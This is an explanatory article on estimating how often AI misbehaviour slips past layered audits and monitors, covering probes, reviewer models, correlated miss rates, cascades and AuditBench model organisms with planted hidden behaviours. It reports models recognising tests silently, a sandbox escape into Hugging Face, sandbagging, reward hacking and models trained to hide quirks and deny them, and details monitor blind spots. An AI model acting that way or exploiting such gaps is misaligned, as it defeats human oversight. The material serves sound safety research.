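# Estimating how often misbehaviour slips past every layer of interpretability and monitoring

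## What the layers are and what counts as a miss

AI developers check their most capable models for misbehaviour before release and while the models are running. Misbehaviour here includes deceiving people, acting without authorisation and manipulating a test. Every check misses some of it, so developers run several and need to know the probability that misbehaviour gets past all of them. To estimate this, they have to measure how often each check fails, find out whether the checks fail on the same cases, and account for activity that no check sees. The estimate can then support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

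A *layer* is one check that can raise an alert about a model or its actions. (Engineers use the same word for the successive stages of computation inside a neural network, which is a different thing; "network layer" will do for that.)

### What each layer reads

The first layer is an audit before release. In the behavioural part of the audit, auditors put the model in invented situations and observe what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of test tasks and AI agents that try to get the model to misbehave. In the other part, auditors use interpretability tools to read the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output.

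A model's visible reasoning can disagree with what a tool reads from its activations. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that turns activations into English text. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's output contained phrases such as "safety evaluation context". Across 16 evaluations, the rate of test recognition according to the tool was above 5% in ten, while the rate in the model's own words was near zero in most. However, Anthropic trained the tool to produce text from which a second module can rebuild the original activation, which is not quite the same as training it to describe the model's thinking accurately.

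Some failures appear only in real use, however good the audit. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) studies live interactions for this reason. The remaining layers therefore monitor the model while it runs, usually starting with the checks that need the fewest resources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's four-layer system, which follows the same order.

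Activation probes come first. In the baseline version that Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe, developers collect labelled examples and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one network layer. The probe then computes a score

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A score near 1 means that the activations resemble those of the bad examples. This costs very little, because the model has computed $a$ anyway, and OpenAI can afford to run such classifiers on every token (roughly, every word fragment) that a model produces, as SecurityWeek reported. A simple probe has no access to the purpose of the task or to the network logs, except insofar as the activations happen to reflect them.

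A reviewer is a language model that reads another model's transcript and scores it for misbehaviour. OpenAI's reviewer gets the recent conversation, the agent's written reasoning and its use of tools, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The written reasoning matters because whether an action is innocent can depend on why the model took it. It helps only while it stays informative and legible, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog.

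When a reviewer flags something, investigating agents take over. These are also language models, but they have more time and more evidence. According to NDTV Profit, they receive the purpose of the evaluation and transcripts of the agent's earlier work, and they can run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive workloads, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and system telemetry. These logs are a different kind of evidence, because a misleading account in a model's reasoning doesn't alter a separately kept record of its connections.

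Human responders read the alerts that remain after the earlier layers, along with the evidence behind them, and decide whether to stop something. They see a tiny part of the traffic and aren't always available. At OpenAI, only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports. Alerts from most other traffic page people only during working hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal use of the coding agent Codex because of false alarms.

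### Why developers stack them

The idea of stacking imperfect defences is much older than language models. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted blaming the individual who caused an accident with examining the conditions under which that individual worked. His "Swiss cheese" model belongs to the second approach. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. The next slice usually has its holes elsewhere, so an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

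*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calculates how much layering defences can help. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the ten together still fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. The paper covers methods of training safe models and sets monitoring aside, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of defences. The Swiss cheese picture doesn't specify whether the holes line up, and the benefit of adding layers depends mostly on that.

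*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues against the hope that interpretability could be the one layer that deception cannot slip past. Some researchers, once including Nanda, had reasoned that examiners should trust what they find inside a model, because a deceptive model can say whatever its examiners want to hear but faking its internal computation looks much harder. Nanda accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but holds that interpretability has problems just as deep. Its tools make errors even when nobody is trying to fool them, and there is no ground truth to compare their output with. He also asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?", because an examiner who finds no sign of deception has not shown that there is none.

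Nanda concluded in favour of a portfolio of methods. Interpretability can add a "de-correlated signal", one whose errors differ from those of behavioural methods, without being very reliable by itself. He doubted that any portfolio would reach high reliability against a system far smarter than people (he suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough meaning of "high"), though he wasn't very confident in his pessimistic forecast about future research. He also thought it was easier to get value from reading a model's written reasoning than from interpretability. One commenter under the post disputed this, arguing that the models most in need of control may reason in a form that people can't read. Another thought that Nanda's standard was too high and that it might be enough to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, without ruling out every instance. That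 would be easier to establish, but the accuracy of any estimated level of deception depends on how well we can estimate what the instrument misses.

The portfolio argument doesn't include a figure for how different the errors are. That they are "de-correlated" is an empirical claim, and checking it requires counting the errors.

### Counting misses

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model produces 12,500 transcripts in a week and 10,000 of them pass through one layer. The layer scores each one and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also, unrealistically, that someone knows which transcripts are bad.

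| Transcripts | Number | Alerts at a strict threshold | Alerts at a loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad, passed through the layer | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Harmless, passed through the layer | 9,900 | 99 | 990 |
| Bypassed the layer | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

The *miss rate* is the share of bad cases on which the layer raises no alert. It is 30% at the strict threshold and 10% at the loose one. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, which is 1% at the strict threshold and 10% at the loose one. The threshold at which developers run the layer is its *operating point*, and it determines both rates. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 20 more bad transcripts but raises 891 more false alarms. At the loose threshold, 90 of 1,080 alerts are real, about one in twelve. That is tolerable if an automated reviewer reads the alerts next, but it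 is too many for a person to read. OpenAI therefore sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms, as Diario TI notes.

*Coverage* is the share of a model's activity that passes through the layers. If the layer in the table is the only one, coverage is 80%. The layer's miss rate doesn't include the 2,500 transcripts that bypassed it. If those contain the same proportion of bad transcripts, there are 25 more. At the loose threshold, the layer's miss rate is 10%, but 35 of the 125 bad transcripts, or 28%, escape. If misbehaviour is more common in the transcripts that bypass the layer, the figure is higher. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety*, trace accidents in Reason's theory to barriers that break down or are absent, and low coverage is an example of an absent barrier. Diario TI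 reports that when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, they found that around 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to read may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026.

Skipping one layer is different from skipping all of them. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's frontier training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. This does not change coverage, but it leaves one fewer chance to catch a bad case.

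Nobody has the first column of the table for real traffic. Developers can count and investigate the alerts, so they learn about the 90 bad transcripts that the layer caught. The ten it missed are among the 8,920 transcripts that triggered no alert, about one in 900, and nothing marks them as bad.

### Four things to fix before quoting a miss rate

The claim that a monitor "misses 10%" has no definite meaning unless it at least specifies the unit being counted. If a layer flags exactly one bad action in each of ten transcripts, and each transcript contains ten bad actions, it misses 90% of the actions but none of the transcripts. If all ten transcripts come from one model, the layer has caught that model ten times. False alarm rates also depend on the unit. A rate of 0.1% per action can put a false alert on up to 5% of transcripts that contain fifty harmless actions. Published systems use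 different units. In two papers that *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compares, Anthropic's classifiers judge the input and output of an exchange together, while Google DeepMind's judge only inputs. Their miss rates wouldn't be comparable even on the same conversations.

A miss rate also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Both of those systems look for misuse by people, such as seeking help with chemical weapons in Anthropic's case or cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's. A low miss rate on such misuse is no evidence about a model that deceives its own developers. Pooling several kinds of misbehaviour into one figure doesn't help, because the figure then depends on how common each kind is in the test set. If a layer catches every blatant break-out from a test environment but no subtle deception, its miss rate is 10% on a test set with 90 break-outs and 10 deceptions, and 90% on a set with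 the proportions reversed.

The alert threshold also has to be fixed because, as the table shows, both the miss rate and the false alarm rate depend on it. No single threshold gives the miss rate of the loose setting and the false alarm rate of the strict one, so the two shouldn't be quoted together as one layer's performance.

People leave out the time limit most often. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with strengthened monitors running. Diario TI reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, but that nobody independent has published a validation of the replay. That alert counts as a miss if the limit is ten minutes and as a catch if it is a day. The sensible limit depends on how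 quickly the harm becomes permanent. It is the time from the act until the damage can't be undone, minus the time responders need to act on the alert. Any hours an alert waits for someone to come to work also count against the limit.

### Dispositions and acts

Audits and monitors also check for different things. In a footnote, Nanda distinguishes evaluation, which checks whether a model is thinking misaligned thoughts, from monitoring, which checks whether it is now knowingly taking high-stakes actions against its developers' wishes. The unit for an audit is the model, and a miss means passing a model that has a hidden disposition to misbehave. The unit for a monitor is the act of misbehaviour, or the transcript that contains it, and a miss means the act happens without a timely alert.

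The miss rate for audits is a share of models, while the miss rate for monitoring is a share of acts, so multiplying them works only in a special case. Suppose an audit passes 20% of models with a bad disposition and monitoring misses 10% of bad acts. The product, 2%, is a bad model's chance of getting away with something only if the model commits exactly one bad act.

Let the audit's miss rate be $a$, the monitor's miss rate $m$, and the number of bad acts that a released model commits $n$. Assume for simplicity that the audit stops every model it catches and that the monitor's misses are independent from one act to the next. The chance that a model with the disposition gets through the audit and commits at least one unnoticed act is

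$$a\,\bigl(1 - (1 - m)^n\bigr)$$

The chance that the model gets through the audit and at least one of its acts goes unnoticed is about 13% for ten acts and close to 20% for fifty. The chance that it gets through the audit and *all* its acts go unnoticed is $a\,m^n$, which is two in a hundred billion for ten acts. Both chances depend on the same two miss rates. Which one matters depends on whether a single unnoticed act is enough to do the damage or the model has to act repeatedly, giving the monitor many chances to expose it.

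The formula gives the right estimate only if $m$ is the monitor's miss rate on bad acts by models that have already passed the audit. A model whose disposition was hard to find in the audit may also be harder than average to catch in the act, so the monitor's miss rate on other bad acts needn't apply.

An audit doesn't supply $n$ either. A model with a bad disposition may never meet the situation that triggers it, and a model with no lasting bad aim can still do something harmful once. Test behaviour is an uncertain guide to how often either will happen. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings *more* often in production than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were of some use for ranking models, but a ranking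 doesn't show how many bad acts a given model will commit in a year of use.

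## How the miss rates of single layers combine

Monitoring usually has more than one layer. If a probe and a reviewer both watch a model, the monitor's miss rate $m$ is the fraction of misbehaviour that both miss. Developers can calculate it by multiplying the probe's miss rate by the fraction of the probe's misses that the reviewer also misses. They can't get that second fraction by testing the probe and the reviewer separately.

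### Two layers in parallel

In a *parallel arrangement*, every layer sees every case and one alert is enough to catch it. A bad case escapes only if all the layers miss it. For two layers A and B,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A missed})$$

The last factor is B's *conditional miss rate*, its miss rate among the cases A missed. This equation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any two layers. The better-known product rule uses B's ordinary miss rate instead. That is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that B does equally well on the cases A missed and on bad cases in general. Dung and Mai's figure of one failure in ten billion for ten techniques comes from the product rule.

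Suppose layer A misses 20% of bad cases and layer B misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 2% of bad cases get past both layers. If B instead misses 28% of the cases that A misses, 5.6% get past both, nearly three times as many. Testing each layer separately would give 20% and 10% either way.

A common way to express the overlap is a correlation coefficient, $r$. Write 1 for each bad case that a layer misses and 0 for each one it catches, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' columns of ones and zeros. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

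$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.036 to the independent figure of 0.02 and gives 0.056.

Even someone who knows nothing about $r$ can set limits. The two layers can't both miss a case more often than the better layer misses one, and if their miss rates add up to more than 1 they must overlap somewhat. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

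$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

In this example, the joint miss rate can range from 0 to 0.1. *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (Wong and Ben Chaouch, 2026) gives the matching limits for the correlation $r$, which are about −0.17 and 0.67 here. The maximum is below 1 because two layers with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same cases. A seemingly modest correlation of 0.3 is therefore almost halfway to the maximum.

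| Out of 1,000 bad cases | Independent ($r=0$) | $r=0.3$ | Largest overlap ($r=0.67$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 20 | 56 | 100 |
| Only A misses | 180 | 144 | 100 |
| Only B misses | 80 | 44 | 0 |
| Both catch | 720 | 756 | 800 |

Medicine has the same problem with repeated diagnostic tests, and some of its data show large overlaps. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, looked at patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test missed one of ten cancers, and the second missed that one and another. Together they caught nine of ten, no more than the first test alone, whereas two independent tests that each catch 90% would together catch 99%. The miss rates are those of the example above with the layers swapped, and the overlap is as large as it can be. With only ten cancers,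 the 95% confidence interval for the pair's detection rate runs from 60% to 98%. Repeating one test is also an extreme case, closer to running the same reviewer twice than to adding a probe.

Different tests for the same thing can also miss many of the same cases. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) compared nine antibody tests on samples from people with confirmed COVID-19. Across the 36 possible pairs, both tests detected the infection 1.42 times as often, on average, as they would if the tests were independent. If two tests each caught 60% of infections, a factor of 1.42 would mean that about 31% of infections would get past both, compared with 16% under the product rule. These medical figures are no substitute for measurements of the overlap between AI monitors, which researchers have made separately.

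The correlation matters most when each layer rarely misses. If both layers have the same miss rate $p$, the conditional miss rate is $p + r(1-p)$, which can't fall below $r$ however small $p$ becomes. Suppose $r = 0.3$ and engineers reduce both miss rates from 10% to 1% without changing the correlation. Under the product rule, the combined miss rate would fall a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. It actually falls about twelvefold, from 3.7% to 0.31%.

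Analysts must calculate $r$ from bad cases alone. Over a mixture of bad and harmless cases, any two decent layers mostly agree because both respond to misbehaviour. If two layers make independent errors, and each misses 10% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, their correlation on an equal mixture is about 0.8, which reflects their accuracy rather than any shared blind spots.

### Cascades

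In a *cascade*, a later layer sees only the cases that an earlier layer passed on to it. If a probe decides which transcripts a reviewer reads, the reviewer can't catch anything the probe missed, so the system catches a bad case only if both layers do. The combined miss rate is then

$$P(\text{at least one misses}) = p_1 + p_2 - P(\text{both miss})$$

With the same two layers as before, a cascade's miss rate is 28% if the misses are independent and 24.4% if $r = 0.3$. Positive correlation raises the miss rate of a parallel arrangement, which fails when both layers miss, but lowers that of a cascade, which succeeds when both catch. The formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, add the same covariance term (the part of the correlation formula after the plus sign) to the probability that both tests miss and to the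 probability that both catch.

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in terms of the second test's performance. Under positive dependence, the second test does better than usual on cases that the first test caught and worse than usual on cases that it missed. In the example with $r = 0.3$, B catches 94.5% of the bad cases that A catches and only 72% of those that A misses. In a cascade, the only bad cases that reach B are those that A catches, so B does better than usual on the cases it receives.

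This is no reason to prefer a cascade for catching more. At $r = 0.3$ the cascade still misses more than four times as many bad cases as the parallel arrangement, and it can never miss fewer than its worse stage does alone. Developers accept this because cascades are cheap. Take the invented week of 10,000 monitored transcripts, of which the probe flagged 1,080 at its loose threshold. In a cascade the reviewer reads 1,080 transcripts. In a parallel arrangement it reads all 10,000, or 8,920 if it skips those that the probe has already flagged. (Böttcher and colleagues use "parallel" and "series" for the timing of tests, but what determines the miss rate is the rule for turning results into an alert. Skipping transcripts that already have an alert doesn't change it.)

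Cascades also reduce false alarms, but by less when the layers' false alarms are correlated. Suppose each layer raises false alarms on 1% of harmless transcripts. Over the 9,900 harmless transcripts in that week, a cascade with independent false alarms produces about one false alert and a parallel arrangement about 197. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, the cascade produces about 30 and the parallel arrangement 168. The correlation of false alarms can differ from the correlation of misses. For example, Fanshawe and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.48 for patients without cancer and 0.67 for those with it.

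One remedy for the cascade's weakness is to send the second stage some of the cases that the first stage didn't flag. Sending a random 5% of them, the share OpenAI samples, catches few of the bad cases that A missed. Out of 1,000 bad cases, A misses 200, and the sample contains about ten of those. If the two stages' misses are independent, B catches nine of the ten, which lowers the combined miss rate from 28% to 27.1%. At $r = 0.3$, B catches about seven. Such a sample is mainly useful for estimating how much A misses.

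Real systems mix the two arrangements. A probe and a reviewer may each be able to raise an alert, but if a person must confirm the alert before anything stops, the person is a cascade stage behind both. Suppose the two automated layers together miss 5.6% of bad cases and the person wrongly dismisses 10% of the true alerts. The whole system then misses about 15% of bad cases. Improving the probes and reviewers, or adding more, can't bring the miss rate below 10% unless doing so also gives the person better evidence.

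### Three layers and more

For a third layer C, the chain rule needs one more factor, C's miss rate among the cases that both A and B missed. The correlation formula doesn't extend as easily, because the three miss rates and three pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three layers miss together.

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of bad cases, and the correlation between any two layers' misses is exactly zero. All three columns below fit that description.

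| Out of 1,000 bad cases | Never all three | Fully independent | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Exactly two miss | 120 | 96 | 0 |
| Exactly one misses | 360 | 384 | 480 |
| None misses | 520 | 512 | 480 |

In every column, each layer misses 200 cases and each pair of layers shares 40 misses, the number expected if the two layers are independent. In the last column, every pair shares the same 40 misses, perhaps because those cases are all in a language that none of the layers handles. Someone who tested the layers two at a time would find no correlation and multiply the miss rates to get 0.8%, but the parallel arrangement misses 4%.

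The ranking also depends on the alert rule. If the rule requires alerts from at least two of the three layers, the system misses every case that two or more layers miss. This happens in 12% of cases in the first column, 10.4% in the second and 4% in the last, so the shared blind spot lowers the miss rate under this rule.

A formula that Bahadur derived in 1961, which *Parametric families on large binary spaces* (2010) sets out, identifies the missing quantity. It starts from the independent product and multiplies it by a correction containing the pairwise correlations and further terms for larger groups. For three layers with equal miss rates $p$,

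$$P(\text{all miss}) = p^3\left[1 + (r_{12}+r_{13}+r_{23})\,z^2 + r_{123}\,z^3\right], \qquad z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Here $r_{123}$ is a three-way correlation, which tests of only two layers at a time cannot measure. Suppose each layer has a miss rate of 20%, so that $z$ is 2, and each pairwise correlation is 0.3. An analyst who sets $r_{123}$ to zero for convenience gets a combined miss rate of 3.7%, but the same miss rates and pairwise correlations are consistent with any value from 0 to 8.8%.

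Pairwise correlations still narrow the range. If three events each have probability $p$, with $p$ at most 1/3, and nothing else is known, the chance that all three occur can be anywhere from 0 to $p$, as shown by the extreme cases in *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2025). For miss rates of 20%, pairwise correlations of 0.3 lower the maximum from 20% to 8.8%. Strong correlations can narrow the range further. In an example by Wong and Ben Chaouch, three events have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and correlations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their solver returns one distribution that fits, in which all three events occur together 16.9% of the time, but any value from 14.3% to 19.6% would also fit. For larger numbers of events, *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the highest possible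 probability that at least one event occurs when every pair is independent. If the events are alerts from different layers, this is the best-case probability that at least one layer raises an alert.

The number of unknowns grows quickly as layers are added. Five layers have five miss rates and ten pairwise correlations, but their joint distribution has 31 free quantities. For a parallel arrangement, developers can avoid estimating all 31 by running every layer on the same bad cases and counting the cases that all of them miss. However, few cases remain to be counted after the first layers. In the two-layer example with $r = 0.3$, both layers miss 56 of 1,000 bad cases, so a third layer's conditional miss rate has to be measured on those 56.

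Simulated misses can be less correlated than intended. A common way to simulate correlated yes-or-no outcomes is to draw correlated numbers from a normal distribution and apply a threshold to each. Wong and Ben Chaouch tried this with target correlations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. When they used the targets as the correlations of the underlying numbers, the outcomes had correlations of only 0.05, 0.21 and 0.57. An analyst can make the same mistake by measuring the correlation between two layers' *scores* and entering it as $r$ in the formula for misses. The relation between the two correlations also depends on the thresholds, so a value of $r$ measured at one set of thresholds may not hold at another.

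### Combining scores instead of alerts

The analysis so far uses only whether each layer raised an alert. This discards information, because a score just below the threshold counts the same as a score near zero. Two layers can both give a transcript a fairly high suspicion score without either raising an alert.

The alternative is to combine the scores first and apply one threshold at the end. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores for a case, the *likelihood ratio* is

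$$\ell(s_1,s_2) = \frac{P(s_1,s_2 \mid \text{bad})}{P(s_1,s_2 \mid \text{harmless})}$$

which measures how much more common this pair of scores is among bad cases than among harmless ones. The system raises an alert when the ratio exceeds a threshold. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule based on the same scores has a lower miss rate at the same false alarm rate.

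Both probabilities in the ratio are joint probabilities, so multiplying a separate ratio for each layer is correct only if the scores are independent among bad cases and also among harmless ones. Suppose high probe scores and high reviewer scores are each ten times as common among bad transcripts as among harmless ones. If the scores are independent within both groups, two high scores give a ratio of 100. With one bad transcript for every 99 harmless ones, a transcript with two high scores is then bad about half the time. If the reviewer instead gives a high score exactly when the probe does, multiplying the ratios would count the same evidence twice. The correct ratio is still 10, and the transcript is bad about 9% of the time.

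Estimating the joint distribution of the two layers' scores is fairly easy for harmless cases, because nearly all traffic is harmless. For bad cases, developers need a labelled collection in which both layers have scored every case. This collection has to be larger than one for studying each layer separately, because it has to cover a two-dimensional grid of scores. The lemma's guarantee applies to the true distributions, but an estimate from a few hundred test cases may overfit those cases or become inaccurate when the misbehaviour changes.

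A combined score with a single threshold works like one layer, so developers can measure its miss rate directly on bad cases that they didn't use to build it. They don't need a correlation formula, because this measurement already includes the overlap between the original layers.

*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) applied likelihood ratios to monitors under a limited budget. It shows that two monitors together can outperform either one alone. In a code review setting, the resulting system had more than twice the recall of a naive baseline. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so the baseline must have missed more than half of the bad outputs. How many the better system still missed depends on the baseline's recall, since doubling a recall of 10% leaves 80% of bad outputs uncaught, while doubling a recall of 45% leaves 10%.

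## Measuring an audit on models with planted behaviours

An audit's miss rate is awkward to measure because it is a share of models, so estimating it takes many models already known to have a bad disposition. Researchers therefore create *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They give these to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The share of organisms on which the auditors fail is an estimate of the audit's miss rate.

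The first of these auditing games used human teams. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 on a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective (it aimed to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it), and three of the four teams found it. The same year, the UK AI Security Institute ran games on models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Auditors who could only exchange text with those models failed to identify them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who recount both results in *AuditBench*, point out that such games need auditors who have time available, and that nobody can play again after learning the answer. Four attempts on one model are also weak evidence about any other model. AuditBench has 56 models and uses an AI agent as the auditor.

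### Planting the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it classifies its task as producing synthetic data.

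The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which show the assistant engaging in the behaviour. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. These documents contain no demonstrations, but after training the model behaves as they describe.

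Many of these models then admitted the behaviour when asked. In the March 2026 post that announced the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on 51%. Auditing a model that confesses is too easy to be informative, so a second round of training taught the models not to confess. An automated interrogator extracted confessions from a stand-in model, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. According to the post, KTO reduced confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of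 suppressing confession.

### Checking that the behaviour is there

If training failed to plant the behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing is right, but the result is still scored as a miss. Suppose an audit is scored as missing the behaviour in 40 of 100 models, and 20 of those 40 never had it. The apparent miss rate is 40%, but the real one is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had a language model score the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, though a model could meet that standard with only a small difference.

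Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set a higher threshold in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They wanted clean test cases for a new auditing method, so they preregistered two conditions. A model organism had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the unmodified base model's had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 AuditBench organisms they screened passed. The six that failed included the ones meant to flatter users, to defer to users' mistakes and to favour Russia's interests subtly in policy discussions.

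These were smaller organisms, built on Qwen3-14B with transcripts and KTO, so the result doesn't show that the Llama organisms behind AuditBench's main figures are defective. Some may also have failed because the base model already shows the behaviour. If it already flatters people a great deal, for example, no organism can flatter them much more. But a researcher who relied on the labels and skipped the check would have included six doubtful cases among the 13.

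Dropping the organisms that fail leaves only those whose behaviour shows clearly when triggered, so the miss rate measured on them is probably too low for subtler behaviours. For example, a model that favours one country in 30% of policy questions fails the check and is dropped, but an audit might miss exactly this kind of model.

Training can also introduce defects unrelated to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of their agent's audits and found that in about a fifth, the target had continued past the end of its reply and written the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was a bug that, on average, put a user's message where the assistant's answer belonged in 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst model,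 the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and on inspection the few remaining flags were false positives. A defect like this could lower the miss rate by giving auditors a clue that they wouldn't find in a natural model, or raise it by using up their time.

### One audit, step by step

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions state that PRISM-4 has a planted quirk. It can always chat with the target and change the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and every configuration except the baseline adds one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the true description and counts the run as a success if any of them captures the core of the behaviour, but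 vague guesses don't count. The agent audits each model 16 times with each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

Some tools change only how the agent gets text out of the target. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each also comes in a *scaffolded* version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them and returns the results. Petri, an automated auditing program, examines the target in advance and gives the agent summaries of what happened.

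| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

A single run with the best tool, scaffolded text completion, misses the planted behaviour 42% of the time, but that figure depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. On document-trained models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so the overall success rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. For the same 14 behaviours, the miss rate is therefore 13% or nearly 70%, depending on the training. Text completion may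 work so well on the document-trained models because they are continuing the kind of text they trained on.

White-box tools read or alter the target's activations, and how well they work also depends on the training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five. Two add a *steering vector* to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confessing. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features with readable labels. The fourth, the logit lens, converts intermediate activations into the words they predict. The fifth, an *activation oracle*, is a model that describes activations in plain English.

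| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | down 3.8 points |

The last group is the hardest. The agent found the behaviour in 22.2% of runs, averaged over all the configurations. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

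The results may overstate how well the tools work on the SFT models. The researchers tuned the tools' settings on 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, and included these models in the reported results. All 12 had been trained with SFT not to confess. Part of the advantage in the first row could come from that tuning, and the advantage disappears on the KTO models, which the researchers did not use for tuning.

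### Evidence the agent had and didn't use

A tool can turn up the right evidence without helping the agent. To measure the evidence separately, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on fixed prompts with no agent involved. They asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output would have pointed an auditor who didn't know it in the right direction. Several tools that did well on this test didn't raise the agent's success rate, a difference the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap".

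Part of the explanation is that the agent never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On document-trained models with behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably surfaced, the agent with the unscaffolded tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

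Other tools distracted the agent from things it would otherwise have done well. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri. The agent identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone, but it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour.

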